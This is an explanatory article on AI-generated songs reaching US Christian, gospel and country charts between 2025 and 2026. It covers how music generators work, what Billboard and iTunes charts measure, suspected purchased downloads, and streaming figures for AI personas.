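# AI-generated songs on the Christian, gospel and country charts

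## How AI songs are made and how music charts count them

Since late 2025, songs with AI-generated vocals and instruments have appeared on U.S. music charts, including several run by Billboard, the trade magazine whose weekly rankings the American music business follows most closely. Many of the songs are Christian, gospel or country. That surprised people because listeners in these genres care a good deal about who is singing. Gospel singers testify to what God has done in their own lives, and country audiences like to believe that the singer has lived through the hard times in the song.

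### From a text box to a recording

AI songs are made with music generators such as Suno and Udio. The user types a description of a style, with or without lyrics, and gets back a finished recording. Neither company has published how its system works. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) lists both as "undisclosed architecture", up to and including Suno's version 6 of September 2026. *Auditing Training Data in Generative Music Models via Black-Box Membership Inference* (2026), a paper on how outsiders might detect which recordings were used to train a generator, also lacks this information.

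The general method is public, though, because research groups have built and documented similar systems. One of them, HeartMuLa, was released in January 2026. *HeartMuLa* (2026) presents the system as proof that academic-scale data and computing can match Suno. This is the developers' assessment of their own work, and even a perfect match in sound would not show that Suno works the same way inside. HeartMuLa is still a fair guide to the steps.

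Training starts with recordings. The HeartMuLa team kept about 100,000 hours of audio after removing songs that scored badly on automatic quality ratings or whose lyrics did not match the singing. Software then divided the lyrics into verses, choruses and other sections, and tagged each song by genre, instruments, mood, the singer's gender and timbre, region and topic. The model learned which sounds tend to go with which tags. The team gave the model a song's genre tag 95% of the time, its mood tag about a third of the time and its topic tag only 10% of the time, because they judged that genre influences the music most. Nobody outside Suno and Udio knows how much gospel or country went into their systems, so outsiders can't tell whether the training favored those genres.

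Raw audio is too bulky to learn from directly. A three-minute stereo song at HeartMuLa's sampling rate holds about 17 million numbers. A program called a codec therefore cuts the sound into slices, 12.5 to the second, and describes each slice with eight codes, each chosen from a list of 8,192. The first code roughly approximates the slice, and each later code corrects some of the remaining error, a process Modrzejewski and colleagues compare to refining a sketch. This reduces the three-minute song to 18,000 codes.

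The model then generates a song much as a chatbot writes text, by choosing one word after another. It reads the tags and lyrics and chooses the codes for the first slice, then the second, each time taking account of everything before. In HeartMuLa, a large network picks the first code of every slice, which carries the broad shape of the music, and a network a tenth of its size fills in the other seven. Each code is picked at random from the likely candidates, with likelier ones picked more often, so the same prompt gives a different song every time. In *Muse* (2026), another open system, words and sounds share a single vocabulary, and one language model continues the sequence. Some other systems start from random noise and refine the whole song in repeated passes, while others use one model to write a plan and a second to turn it into audio.

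A further round of training adjusts the model to produce songs more like its best attempts. The HeartMuLa team generated four takes for each prompt and used software to score how well they fitted their tags, how clearly they pronounced the lyrics and how good they sounded, then trained the model to favor the higher-scoring takes. Modrzejewski and colleagues note that such tuning can reduce variety. It also rewards songs for sounding like their genre label.

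In the last stage, decoding, a separate network shapes random noise into sound that fits the codes. This takes ten steps and restores detail lost in compression. HeartMuLa can make songs of up to six minutes, and in its developers' tests the whole process took a little over a minute on average. Kristin Robinson, who covers AI for Billboard, said in Science Friday's *AI Music Is On The Charts. Where Does It Go From Here?* (2026) that she could still hear a slight scratchiness in AI songs, but that a phone speaker easily hides it.

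In the system behind *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026), the user writes a style description, which sets the genre, instruments, mood and production, and lyrics, which include the words, cues for the voice and the order of sections. Someone who types only these decides what the song is about and roughly how it will sound, while the model produces the melody, the chords, and the particular voice and its phrasing. Users can control some of this by supplying a reference recording or by editing. Suno lists both among the functions of version 6, along with work on a song's separate tracks. Users also choose which take to keep, which may be their most important decision because the takes vary in quality. The composer Laurie Spiegel, who was writing music software in the 1970s, told Science Friday that prompting resembles putting notes on staff paper, since both are indirect and the result is not quite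 what one had in mind.

Robinson also thinks gospel, Christian and country music attract so many AI songs because generators do best in niche genres that are "fairly formulaic". She gave country as the example, with its simple chords, familiar order of verses and choruses, and stock themes. This is plausible, but it is an impression rather than a finding, and a great deal of pop is just as formulaic.

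### Generated songs, assisted songs and invented singers

"AI music" covers several practices, and the evidence depends on which one is meant. Here, an AI-generated song is a recording in which a generative model produced the vocals and instruments, regardless of who wrote the words. In an AI-assisted song, people made a substantial part of the music and AI made the rest. An AI persona is an invented performer, with a name, face and biography, that someone uses to release AI-generated songs.

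Xania Monet, whose songs climbed Billboard's gospel charts in 2025, is a persona. Telisha "Nikki" Jones of Mississippi, who regards herself as a poet, uses the character to turn her poetry into songs. Jones writes the words, and AI generates the recordings. Robinson expects defenders of such acts to compare them with Gorillaz, the cartoon band that the musician Damon Albarn helped to create. The comparison holds only for the invented faces, because people sing and play on Gorillaz records.

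Assisted songs are much harder to spot. The producer Timbaland has described AI as an assistant that suggests other ways to arrange his drums. According to Robinson, a "shocking number" of professional songwriters and producers have told her, mostly off the record, that they use Suno in writing sessions. Many of them suspect that songs on the Hot 100, Billboard's main singles chart, already contain undisclosed AI material. Off-the-record remarks are weak evidence of how common this is, but they suggest that any list of "AI songs on the charts" is biased. Reporters can identify a persona by checking whether the singer exists, but they have no similar test for a human star whose chorus began in Suno. If personas are more common in gospel and country than in pop, such lists will exaggerate how much more AI those genres contain than pop does.

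### From the generator to the shops

Suppose a woman writes a lyric about her mother's recovery from illness. She pastes it into an AI song generator, asks for a slow gospel ballad with organ, choir and a low female voice, listens to a dozen takes and keeps one. She opens an account with a distributor such as DistroKid or TuneCore, which sends recordings to online shops and streaming services for a fee or a share of the income. She uploads the file with a title, cover picture, songwriting credits, genre and performer's name, which may be her own or a persona's.

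She needs no record label, studio or contact in radio. If the services' rules on AI allow it, the song can soon be on sale in Apple's iTunes Store and available on Spotify, Apple Music and YouTube Music alongside other new releases. The shops and services report purchases and plays to Luminate, the data company that supplies Billboard, and Billboard uses the totals to compile its charts.

### Christian, gospel and country as industry categories

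The ballad's genre determines which charts it can appear on, and Christian, gospel and country are as much branches of the music business as styles. Contemporary Christian music is the clearest case. In Michigan Public's *Has the Billboard Hot 100 caught the Holy Ghost?* the journalist Kelsey Kramer McGinnis calls it a "media ecosystem" more than a genre. It sounds like whatever mainstream radio is playing, without the references to sex and drugs, and it has its own labels, stations and charts. Much of it now takes its sound from the worship music of very large churches. Businesses sell smaller congregations recordings of the parts they lack, including synthesizers, background vocals and choirs.

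On US charts, gospel mainly means music from Black church traditions. White Southern gospel, with its vocal quartets, is a separate tradition and not the main focus of Billboard's gospel charts. Deborah Smith Pollard, a professor emerita at the University of Michigan-Dearborn, doubts that gospel earns as much as worship music. Churches pay license fees to put song lyrics on screens, but she told Michigan Public that she had never been to a Black church that did so for anything but hymns and spirituals.

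Billboard has separate sets of charts for Christian and gospel songs, but market statistics often combine the two. Luminate's *The New Wave of Christian and Gospel Music* reports that a single "Christian/Gospel" genre grew 8.9% in the part of 2024 it covers, compared with 4% for the industry. That figure doesn't show how much of the growth came from each kind of music. Some artists, including CeCe Winans and Dante Bowe, sing both. When Pew Research Center (2026) sorted the songs on US religious radio by what their artists play, 68% came from artists in contemporary Christian music, 63% from worship artists, 27% from gospel artists and 21% from artists who play country. The shares add up to more than 100% because one artist can belong to several groups.

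Billboard makes the final decision about which genre charts a song belongs on. In 2019 it removed Lil Nas X's "Old Town Road" from its main country chart, saying the song had too few elements of current country music, and a long public argument followed. People who make songs with a generator still have a large influence on how the songs are classified, because they usually name the genre first in the prompt.

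The audience for Christian music was growing well before the AI personas arrived. By June 2025, the human singers Brandon Lake and Forrest Frank had kept songs on the main charts for months (Michigan Public, 2025). Earlier crossovers, such as Lauren Daigle's "You Say" in 2018, had come one at a time.

### What each kind of chart measures

News reports often say that an AI song "topped the charts" without naming the chart. The main kinds of chart differ in what they count and how quickly they change.

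| Chart | What it ranks | How it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Digital song sales (Billboard) | Songs, by paid downloads alone | Weekly; a short burst of buying can be enough |
| Combined, such as Hot Gospel Songs (Billboard) | Songs, by streams, radio play and sales together | Weekly; a high place takes a wider audience |
| Airplay, such as Gospel Airplay (Billboard) | Songs, by play on monitored radio stations | Weekly, but slow, since stations must first adopt the song |
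| Emerging Artists (Billboard) | Performers without a major hit so far, by sales, streams and radio play | Weekly; several modest songs can add up |
| iTunes (Apple) | Songs, by downloads in Apple's own shop | Many times a week; a few hours of buying can show |

The digital song sales charts need the most careful reading. Most people now stream music rather than buy downloads, so a song can rank high with few purchases, especially within a single genre. First place means that more people bought that song in one week than any other in its category, but it does not show how many people listened. The iTunes chart has the same weakness, and it covers a shorter period and only one store. It is also not a Billboard chart, although headline writers sometimes confuse the two.

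A chart that combines sales, streams and airplay is harder to climb on purchases alone than a sales chart. Hot Gospel Songs counted only radio play from 2005 until December 2013, when Billboard added streams and sales and started a separate chart, Gospel Airplay, to keep tracking radio. The change allowed a song that no gospel station plays to enter Hot Gospel Songs if enough people stream or buy it. Airplay is still the hardest to get. On religious stations, ten artists account for 16% of the songs that Pew Research Center collected, so newcomers of any kind must compete with a few very familiar names.

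Billboard's charts also carry dates later than the weeks they cover. The charts dated 17 January 2026 covered 2 to 8 January, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Billboard just made free streams worth more on its US charts*. Anyone linking a chart position to a viral video or a burst of publicity therefore needs to use the week the chart covers, not its date.

### Whether YouTube plays count

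As of early December 2026, they do not count toward any Billboard chart. They did until January 2026 and will again from January 2027.

Billboard first used YouTube data in February 2013, for the Hot 100 and, as Complex reported, for genre charts. It added the data to its main album chart in 2019. In December 2025 YouTube announced that it would stop delivering the data after 16 January 2026, because Billboard counts a paying subscriber's stream for more than a free, ad-supported one and YouTube wanted the two to count equally. Billboard had just narrowed the gap, but not by enough to satisfy Lyor Cohen, YouTube's head of music. The withdrawal covered the main site, YouTube Music and the short videos called Shorts, and according to PPC Land's *YouTube pulls the plug on Billboard charts after streaming weight dispute* it applied to the genre charts too.

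The two sides settled in November 2026. Under the new formula, 1,500 free streams will equal one album sale, down from 2,500 now, and the figure for paid streams will stay at 1,000. Stereogum's *YouTube Streams Will Once Again Count Toward Billboard Charts* (2026) reports that the first charts with YouTube data will be dated 16 January 2027 and cover listening from 1 to 7 January.

These dates limit what anyone can infer from enthusiasm on YouTube. A gospel song that entered a combined chart in the autumn of 2025 may have owed part of its place directly to YouTube plays, but a song that charted in the spring or summer of 2026 could not have. Digital song sales charts have never counted plays. For most of this period, then, a popular video could help a song only indirectly, when people heard it on YouTube and went on to buy it, stream it elsewhere or ask a radio station for it. That may happen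 often, but view counts and friendly comments do not show that it does.

Houghton (2026), in *Free Streams Count More on Billboard Charts, YouTube Returns*, warns that year-on-year comparisons will need caveats because a year of YouTube data is missing and a new formula follows it. A performer whose following is mostly on YouTube will have looked smaller on the combined charts in 2026 than in 2025, and may seem to surge in January 2027 without gaining any listeners. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining YouTube Charts*, explains that YouTube also publishes its own charts, which rank songs by views. A place on one of those charts has no bearing on Billboard. The Express Tribune reported that YouTube planned to keep sending its data to Luminate, so a Luminate stream total in a newspaper story may include plays that Billboard left out of the chart cited in the same story.

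## What the charts recorded

Xania Monet, Telisha Jones's AI persona, began appearing on Billboard's charts in September 2025. Her R&B song "How Was I Supposed to Know?" topped a sales chart and reached No. 30 on Adult R&B Airplay in November, according to WDEF's *AI Artist Xania Monet Debuts On Adult R&B Airplay Chart*. Billboard, quoted by France in *Xania Monet is the first AI-powered artist to debut*, said no other known AI artist had earned enough radio play to enter one of its airplay charts.

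Other acts soon followed, and Billboard began to list them. VICE's *At Least One AI-Generated Artist Has Appeared on the Billboard Charts* reported that at least six AI or AI-assisted acts had debuted within a few months, and that at least one had charted in each of the previous four weeks. Neon Music reported that the run had reached six weeks by mid-November, and FOX6's *Walk My Walk* (2025) gave Billboard's total as at least seven acts.

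### How Billboard identified AI acts

The first six acts were Monet, Breaking Rust, ChildPets Galore, Unbound Music, Enlly Blue and Juno Skye, which some outlets spell Juno Sky. Soap Central's fuller list, *Solomon Ray to Xania Monet, a list of AI artists*, includes Cain Walker.

The evidence that these acts use AI is stronger for some than for others. Jones openly uses Suno. Some of the others are anonymous accounts, as TechRound points out, so reporters have to judge from the sound, the pictures and the lack of any trace of a real singer. Neon Music still called Cain Walker a "suspected" AI artist in a week when he had two songs in the country sales top ten. Billboard uses the phrase "AI or AI-assisted", which doesn't specify how much of each recording a machine made.

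*AI-Generated Song Tops Country Sales Chart* (Moderelli, 2025) quotes Billboard's warning that its count "could be higher" because AI use was getting harder to recognize. MusicRadar's *Even Better Than The Real Thing?* adds that AI songs may have charted before Monet without anyone noticing. Songs low on a chart are also easy to miss, because Billboard publishes dozens of charts a week and few reporters look into the singer at No. 20 on a genre's sales chart. VICE counts acts and FOX6 counts songs, so a persona with three songs on a chart would add one to VICE's total and three to FOX6's.

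According to Saving Country Music's *From Bad to Catastrophic*, Billboard marks an entry as a "virtual act" once it identifies the act as AI-generated, but leaves it on the chart.

Smalley reports in *You call THAT art?* that Xander Zellner, a senior music data analyst at Billboard, noticed many of the AI songs landing on Christian charts. His observation is the most direct support for the idea that religious music stands out, but it covers only a handful of songs in one autumn. Two of the first six acts, Unbound Music and Enlly Blue, were on the rock sales chart, and only Breaking Rust was country.

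### The Christian, gospel and country entries

Axios' *Synthetic soul* reports that Solomon Ray, a gospel persona, topped a Billboard sales chart in November 2025. The 2026 entries in the table are iTunes chart positions that Roger Friedman of the entertainment site Showbiz411 noted as he saw them. He reported a singer called Arthur Hayes at No. 1 in July (*AI Alert*, 2026) and another religious song at No. 1 in November (*Number 1 on iTunes*, 2026).

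| Act and song | Chart and highest reported place | When | AI's part | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xania Monet, "Let Go, Let God" | Hot Gospel Songs, No. 3 | Autumn 2025 | Voice and music; Jones writes most of the words | TechRound |
| Xania Monet, "How Was I Supposed to Know?" | R&B Digital Song Sales, No. 1; Hot R&B Songs, No. 20; Adult R&B Airplay, No. 30 | Autumn 2025 | As above | WDEF, TechRound |
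| ChildPets Galore, "The Only Thing I Can Take to Heaven" | Christian Digital Song Sales, No. 14 on its debut | Autumn 2025 | Extent unclear | Smalley |
| Juno Skye | On Billboard's list of charting AI acts | Autumn 2025 | Extent unclear | VICE |
| Breaking Rust, "Walk My Walk" | Country Digital Song Sales, No. 1 | November 2025 | Whole recording | Saving Country Music |
| Cain Walker, "Don't Tread on Me" and two others | Country Digital Song Sales, Nos. 3, 9 and 11 | Chart dated 15 November 2025 | Whole recordings | Saving Country Music |
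| Solomon Ray | Gospel Digital Song Sales, No. 1 | November 2025 | Voice, persona, words and production | Axios |
| Arthur Hayes, of the "group" Gravel & Grace, "Leave the Lamp on, Lord" | iTunes, No. 1 | 23 July 2026 | Whole recording | Friedman |
| Noah Nine, three songs | iTunes top 100 | 23 July 2026 | Whole recordings | Friedman |
| May the Lord Studio, "Tell Me, How Is Heaven?" | iTunes, No. 1 | 2 November 2026 | Made with Suno | Friedman |

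The Billboard positions come from press reports, some of which are careless. Smalley puts "Walk My Walk" at No. 14, which was not its peak position. Lewis's *AI Tops Billboard Charts Again* lists two Solomon Ray songs at Nos. 1 and 2 on "the Billboard Gospel Chart", but Axios specifies that the No. 1 was on the gospel sales chart, not Hot Gospel Songs.

The iTunes rankings are less reliable, because each comes from one reporter who looked at a fast-moving chart on one day. Friedman is also openly hostile to these acts, and gives little evidence that Hayes is artificial beyond 68 "fake videos" on YouTube. In July, Friedman counted nine songs by Gravel & Grace and three by Noah Nine in the iTunes top 100, so two AI acts held 12% of the chart.

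### What a country No. 1 costs

The sales chart dated 15 November 2025 is the best documented because several outlets repeated Billboard's figures. "Walk My Walk" was in its second week at No. 1 and had sold just over 2,000 copies, according to TechRound. Cain Walker's "Don't Tread on Me" was at No. 3 with about 1,000. Taylor Swift's "The Fate of Ophelia" sold 29,000 in the same week.

Global Music Vibe's *AI Country Song Tops Billboard Chart Sparking Music Industry Debate* gives a more exact figure of 2,493 copies, possibly for the week before. Those sales put "Walk My Walk" sixth among downloads in all genres, fewer than 200 copies ahead of the human singer Ella Langley's "Choosin' Texas". Backstage Country's *AI-Created Act Breaking Rust Claims Top Spot on Billboard Country Chart* (2025) repeats an estimate of about 3,000, which looks somewhat high.

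Songs on iTunes usually cost 99 cents or $1.29. Anyone who wanted to buy a whole week's sales would therefore have paid roughly this:

| Copies | What they would match | At $0.99 | At $1.29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Cain Walker at No. 3, country sales | $990 | $1,290 |
| 2,000 | "Walk My Walk" at No. 1, country sales | $1,980 | $2,580 |
| 2,493 | The higher figure for "Walk My Walk" | $2,468 | $3,216 |
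| 29,000 | "The Fate of Ophelia" | $28,710 | $37,410 |

The real cost could be lower still. Complete Music Update's *Eddie Dalton's actually quite modest chart success sparks further debate* explains that a buyer who owns the recording gets back everything except the shop's cut. If the shop keeps 30%, 2,000 copies at 99 cents would cost that buyer about $600 net, plus any distributor's fees. The buyer also wouldn't need to pay for every copy. A song with 1,500 genuine sales would need only 801 more to come first in a week when the runner-up sold 2,300.

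By March 2026 "Choosin' Texas" was selling about 6,000 copies a week, which Michigan Public called a solid number by current standards. A country song with 2,500 sales would have finished far behind it. "Walk My Walk" reached No. 1 partly because "Choosin' Texas", then in second place, had yet to become the year's biggest hit.

These sums don't account for the difficulty of inflating sales. Complete Music Update notes that artificially boosting download sales is against the rules. If a chart compiler counts only one copy per customer, 2,000 sales require 2,000 accounts, each with a payment method. A promoter could recruit real people or hire someone who controls many accounts, but either would add to the cost and leave evidence. Buying 2,000 copies from one account would be cheaper but much easier to catch.

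### Claims that someone bought the places

Saving Country Music, a site that campaigns against AI music, argued in November 2025 that bought downloads were "very likely" behind the chart positions of both Breaking Rust and Cain Walker. It reasoned that few people still download songs and that those who do are unlikely to like these. It also pointed out that at about $1 a copy, $5,000 buys enough downloads to compete for first place. Buying a chart position would therefore be easy and could be worthwhile, but the site produced no purchase records, nobody who admitted taking part, and no evidence about the tastes of people who still buy downloads.

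The streaming charts give the suspicion some support. According to Global Music Vibe, Langley's song sold almost as many downloads as "Walk My Walk" and was No. 3 on Billboard's Country Streaming Songs chart, where "Walk My Walk" did not appear. Downloads bought to raise the song's chart position would produce this pattern, but so would people discovering the song in short videos and buying it without streaming it much.

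Breaking Rust had 2.4 million monthly listeners on Spotify, compared with 1.6 million for Jackson Dean, a human singer then climbing the country radio charts, according to Axios' *America's most-downloaded country artist?* (2025). That suggests a real audience, though plays, like downloads, can be faked, and Saving Country Music suspects that some were. The No. 1 had also become national news by then, and Saving Country Music acknowledges that the coverage brought the song more streams and downloads. Curiosity could explain the song's second week at No. 1 without any cheating, but not its first.

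The same argument arose in spring 2026 over Eddie Dalton, a soul and blues persona created by Dallas Little of Greenville, South Carolina. "Another Day Old" spent nearly a week at No. 1 on iTunes, with other Dalton songs close behind. Showbiz411 (2026) raised the possibility that someone was conning iTunes, since the songs had no traction on streaming services "at all".

Luminate counted 525,000 streams and about 6,900 sales in one week for the three songs that reached the iTunes top ten, according to ARY News' *Eddie Dalton*. That is 76 streams per sale and an average of 2,300 sales per song, about what "Walk My Walk" needed on the country chart. The songs also appeared on iTunes charts in Britain, Australia, Germany, Canada and the Netherlands, The Washington Times (2026) reported. A single buyer would have had to arrange purchases in each country. An organized promoter might have managed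 that, but a scattered audience that found the songs online explains the sales at least as well.

British figures show that this audience may still have been small. "Another Day Old" reached No. 2 on the UK's sales-only singles chart, which newspapers misreported as the official singles chart. That week the song was not in the official top 100, which includes streams, or on Spotify's daily list of the 200 most-played songs in the country. The song at No. 2 on the official chart had 4.1 million Spotify streams in Britain that week.

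Complete Music Update, which reported these figures, suggests that Dalton's place may have come from a small download market, someone gaming the chart, or both. It also notes that streaming fraud can make money because fake streams draw royalties from a pool shared with other artists, whereas buying downloads always loses money and is useful only as advertising. Newspaper stories about an AI singer at No. 1 would be worth far more than $600 to most people trying to launch one.

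Little objects to the phrase "content farm" and says that every video carries an AI label and that many listeners know this and enjoy the music anyway. That answers the charge of misleading listeners but doesn't show who bought the downloads. Only the shops' records could show that. Purchases from thousands of long-standing accounts that also buy other music would disprove the suspicion, while purchases from new accounts that had bought nothing else would nearly prove it. The claim remains plausible but unproved for both Dalton and the country acts.

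### Combined and airplay charts

AI acts have far fewer places on the charts that count streams and radio play. In *Your new favorite band may be AI*, Semancik (2025) reports that Josh Antonuccio, a music industry expert at Ohio University, considers the Breaking Rust No. 1 significant, but Semancik also notes that it is less remarkable than a place on the Hot 100.

The two leading country songs of November 2025 show how large the gap can be. They looked like equals on a few thousand downloads, with "Choosin' Texas" trailing by fewer than 200. "Choosin' Texas" went on to spend 23 weeks at No. 1 on the Hot 100, the longest run in the chart's history. By mid-August 2026 it had 911 million streams in the United States, according to Sherman (2026), in *How Ella Langley's 'Choosin' Texas' became the longest-running No. 1 hit*.

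Breaking Rust did appear on one broader ranking, debuting at No. 9 on Emerging Artists, according to KOTA's *Music industry fends off flood of AI music 'stealing' the charts* (2026). That chart excludes established stars, so the competition is much weaker than on the main country charts.

Monet had the best result in any of the three genres. "Let Go, Let God" had reached No. 21 on Hot Gospel Songs when Pulse Nigeria's *The Number One Song on Billboard Country Chart Is by an AI-Artist* described its early chart run, and it later peaked at No. 3. Hot Gospel Songs is a combined chart, so it is hard to attribute the climb to a few thousand purchases. YouTube plays still counted then, and Monet was getting a lot of publicity, some of it from R&B singers such as SZA and Kehlani who objected to the songs. Many people did listen, though the publicity may explain why.

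Monet also allows a rough comparison between genres, having had a gospel song and an R&B song out in the same season. The gospel song peaked at No. 3 on its combined chart and the R&B song at No. 20. But gospel is a much smaller market than R&B, so the same number of streams takes a song much higher there, and the two songs were different. The peaks therefore aren't good evidence that gospel listeners are more welcoming to AI. A proper comparison of the two audiences would require the number of streams for each song and for the songs around it on the chart.

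Radio airplay doesn't support the idea that these genres are more open to AI-generated songs. Monet's airplay came from adult R&B stations, and no equivalent has been documented on gospel or country radio. TechRound reports that country programmers kept AI voices off their playlists, and the radio consultant Joel Raab says research shows that listeners dislike hearing them. The lack of country airplay therefore reflects programmers' decisions at least as much as listeners' taste.

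### AI songs in pop, dance and soul

"Rubberz", a synth-pop song by the Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin, has placed higher than any other AI-generated song on the Hot 100, the main US singles chart. It reached No. 58 in summer 2026. Stereogum's *Treblo Appears To Confirm Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Is The First AI-Generated* (2026) calls it the first AI-generated song on that chart.

It took months to establish that AI was involved in "Rubberz". Some listeners suspected it before the song was released, and Fenix Flexin and his producer denied it. Then another producer, Medasin, showed how easily Treblo, a music generator, could reproduce the vocal style, and pointed out that a file of an early snippet had Treblo's former name in its title. Fenix Flexin responded by posting the song's separate tracks, but Medasin replied that software can split any finished recording into such tracks. Finally,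 Treblo released a tool for recognizing its own output, which rated the song "Very likely Treblo". The company claims the tool gives fewer than one false alarm in 10,000.

Catlin (2026) reports in *So, Uh, One of the Songs of the Summer* that Fenix Flexin then admitted that AI had been used but insisted that it had nothing to do with the recording process. Medasin believes that the rapper sang over a finished Treblo song to make it look real. If so, nearly all of "Rubberz" is AI-generated, though it may be AI-assisted if the rapper's account is right. In either case, a human star with a following got further with AI than any persona has, and the song might have been left off every list of AI songs if one producer had been less persistent.

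Dance music has produced the biggest radio success. Josh Fawaz's version of Madonna's "Like a Prayer" became the most-played song on Australian radio in June 2026. Jenke (2026) reports in *Josh Fawaz Adds AI Credit To Madonna Rework Following Backlash* that, after a public argument over how the song was made, new credits on the album version named generative AI for the vocals and, alongside Fawaz, for the drums. It counts as AI-assisted because a person played the synthesizer. It peaked at No. 67 on Australia's main singles chart, so it was more popular with radio stations than with people choosing their own music. In American country, by contrast, AI songs sold downloads but had no success on radio.

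The AI soul and blues singer Eddie Dalton has had a run on iTunes that rivals that of Gravel & Grace. Dalton had eleven songs in the iTunes top 100 at once, according to Defender Network's *AI singer Eddie Dalton sparks debate in music industry standards*. ARY News says the eleven were on the blues chart, which would be much less impressive. The comparison holds either way, because Dalton also reached No. 1 on the overall chart. Another AI act, IngaRose, reached No. 1 on iTunes that spring too, according to Barrientos's *Another Fake AI Performer Just Reached No. 1 on iTunes*.

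Another prominent case in religious music is "We Are Charlie Kirk", which was released days after the conservative activist's assassination in September 2025 and reached No. 1 on Spotify's Viral 50 – Global playlist. Musicology Now describes the performer, Spalexma, as a mysterious artist who had released nearly 300 songs since December 2024, most of them with Christian themes. Viral lists track how quickly a song is spreading, not how many people play it. The song was also about the biggest news story in the country at the time, so its success is weak evidence about Christian listeners in particular.

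In these cases, the three genres seem to stand out on download charts but not elsewhere. Country and religious acts have repeatedly reached No. 1 on sales charts and iTunes, though R&B and soul acts have too. On combined charts, Monet reached No. 3 in gospel, and a synth-pop song made the much more competitive Hot 100. The airplay successes are in R&B and dance.

### What a fair comparison would need

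Lists of AI hits omit, among other things, how many AI songs were released in each genre. Suppose people upload 1,000 AI country songs and 100 AI jazz songs, and four of the country songs and one of the jazz songs reach a chart. Country would have four times as many AI hits, but an AI jazz song would have been two and a half times as likely to chart. We could infer that people like making AI country songs, but not that country fans are easier to please.

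A second missing figure is the total number of places on the charts. On 15 November 2025, three of the top ten songs on the country sales chart were by AI acts, but that week was chosen because the share was extraordinary. A fair test would check every song on each genre's sales chart over a year with the same detection tool and compare the shares of AI songs. It would then do the same for the combined and airplay charts.

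The absence of Christian AI personas from the Hot 100 means almost nothing, because even human Christian stars with labels and radio support rarely reach it. Leaving aside holiday songs and some rap crossovers, fewer than a dozen contemporary Christian songs crossed over to it from Billboard's main Christian chart between 2013 and mid-2025, according to Michigan Public. Country songs often reach the Hot 100, so the absence of AI country songs is more informative.

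Counting songs can overstate how many people are making them. TechRound links both Breaking Rust and Cain Walker to the same songwriter, Aubierre Rivaldo Taylor. If that is right, one person made all three AI songs in the country top ten. On iTunes, Gravel & Grace held nine chart places and Dalton held eleven. A few productive makers can create what looks like a trend across a whole genre, and which genre it is may depend on their tastes.

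Makers also have reasons for choosing a genre that are unrelated to how its listeners feel about AI. According to Saving Country Music, Lil Nas X and his manager later admitted submitting "Old Town Road" as country because it was likely to chart higher there than in hip-hop and create a bigger stir. Anyone with a music generator and last week's sales figures can make the same calculation. An AI song at the top of a country or gospel chart also makes a better news story than one on a dance chart, because people expect country and gospel to resist AI music.

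## Streams, earnings and uploads

Topping a download chart takes fewer sales than it used to. According to Luminate's *Year-End Music Report* (2026), Luke Combs led the country sales chart with 11,100 copies in one week of autumn 2020. Morgan Wallen led it with 5,200 in the same week of 2024, and Breaking Rust with about 2,500 a year later. Reaching first place with so few sales is weak evidence that anyone is still playing the song months later. Streaming totals are better evidence, although they include some fake plays. The published earnings figures are estimates.

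### AI acts and country's most-streamed artists

In April 2026 the news agency AFP reported that AI singers "routinely rank" among the most-streamed country artists in the United States. It named Breaking Rust, Cain Walker, Aventhis and Outlaw Gospel. The full article, published in The Star as *AI-generated artists break through in country music* (2026), mentions no chart, data company or period for the ranking. It also does not define "top-streamed", which could mean the top 20 artists or the top 2,000.

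*Generative AI in Music, Film & TV* (Schomer, 2026) lists Luminate's figures for the US audio and video streams of 14 AI acts up to 26 February 2026. The five country acts among them had 185 million streams in total since their first releases. As a rough comparison, Wallen's album *I'm the Problem* had about 6.3 billion in 2025 alone, 34 times as many.

Individual songs show the same gap. The most-streamed AI-generated song in the country in the first 24 weeks of 2026, Breaking Rust's "Livin' on Borrowed Time", had 19 million audio streams and ranked 4,304th among all songs, according to Luminate's *Midyear Report* (2026). AFP's statement may still be true of a long list of acts, because most have hardly any listeners. But these singers are far less popular than country's stars, and Schomer says their numbers are roughly those of typical emerging artists.

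AFP also said that the trend was limited to country for now. The list of 14 acts contradicts that:

| Main genre, according to Luminate | AI acts | US streams to 26 February 2026 | As a percentage of the genre's US audio streams in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&B, hip-hop and rap | Xania Monet, Georgia Phantom, Nick Hustles | 198 million | 0.06% |
| Country | Breaking Rust, Cain Walker, Drew Meadows, Unbound Music, Aventhis | 185 million | 0.15% |
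| Pop | Ruby Darkrose, Juno Skye | 84 million | 0.05% |
| Gospel and soul | Solomon Ray | 18 million | 0.06% of Christian/gospel |
| Comedy, blues and rock | King Willonius, Enlly Blue, The Velvet Sundown | 37 million | Not calculated |

The percentages are useful only for comparing genres, since the AI totals include video and don't cover the same period as the genre totals. R&B, hip-hop and rap have the most AI listening, but country has more than two and a half times as much relative to the size of its market, which is some evidence that country stands out.

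Gospel's position depends almost entirely on how Monet is classified. Luminate files the act under R&B, although it also had a hit on the gospel chart. If a third of Monet's 117 million streams were for gospel songs, the Christian and gospel figure would rise to 0.19% and overtake country. The figures also depend on which acts are counted, and Schomer warns that nobody can rank AI acts definitively because the industry has no standard way of identifying them. A list of known AI acts probably favors those that made the news, and country and gospel personas got a lot of coverage.

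AI acts account for little of the recent boom in religious music. US audio streams of Christian and gospel music grew 18.5% in 2025, to 30 billion, an increase of about 4.7 billion. Solomon Ray and Monet together had 135 million streams, equal to 3% of that increase, even if every Monet song is counted as gospel. The genre's growth could be one reason people make AI songs for it.

The biggest AI song worldwide in early 2026 was "Papaoutai (Afro Soul)", which is neither country nor gospel. It had 228 million audio streams in 24 weeks, only 8% of them in the United States. Luminate's top five includes both AI-generated and AI-assisted songs, and Breaking Rust came fifth.

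### How long the listeners stay

Monet's weekly streams fell by more than half in six months, from over 7 million in September 2025 to under 3 million by March 2026, according to Billboard's article on Luminate's March 2026 data. Billboard calls Monet the clearest case of a common pattern, in which headlines attract curious listeners who don't become fans.

In September, news broke of a record deal, reportedly worth $3 million, for Monet's creator, Telisha Jones, so curiosity probably accounted for many of those plays. But human singers who suddenly become famous also lose listeners when the news moves on. Showing that AI acts keep fewer listeners would require comparing Monet with human newcomers who had a similar burst of attention. The remaining audience is also substantial, since 2 million streams a week would come to more than 100 million a year.

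Breaking Rust's popularity seems to have lasted somewhat better. "Livin' on Borrowed Time" came out in October 2025 and was still averaging almost 800,000 US audio streams a week in the first half of 2026. Publicity about the chart can't fully explain those streams, because the song that made national news as a No. 1 was a different one, "Walk My Walk".

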